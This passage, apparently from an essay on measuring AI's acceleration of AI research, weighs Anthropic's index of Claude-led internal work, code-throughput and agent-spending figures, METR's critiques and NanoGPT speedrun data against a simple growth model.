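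A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic produced the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each task was, which is a weakness because Claude was judging its own contribution.

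The index measures the share of work that AI leads, so even a perfectly accurate one would not show how fast research is going. A laboratory could automate a quarter of its work without finding improvements any faster, because the remaining work may limit the overall speed. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time, doing it eight times faster speeds up the whole job by only about 36%.

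Spending on AI agents has risen even faster. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The increase shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure progress.

Surveys are a more direct way to ask about speed, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR criticised the use of staff surveys for this reason in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It also argued that the report did not account for the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI can do the whole job. The growth equation supports this second point, since r depends on how strongly improvements feed back into research, and that process can still involve people.

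The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold improvement would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

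METR also gave six AI models the task of improving a highly optimised version from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000. AI agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. If agents quickly find the easy improvements and then stop, their early gains are weak evidence of how they would do on the harder ones.

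In the speedrun, as in the model's search for faster training code, each success also shortens later trials. A training run that once took 33 minutes would now take one minute. But if the contestants spend most of their time thinking of ideas and writing code, a shorter run saves them little time, and s is far below 1. A blind search involves almost no thinking, so it would get nearly the full benefit of faster trials, although it would need many more trials for each gain.
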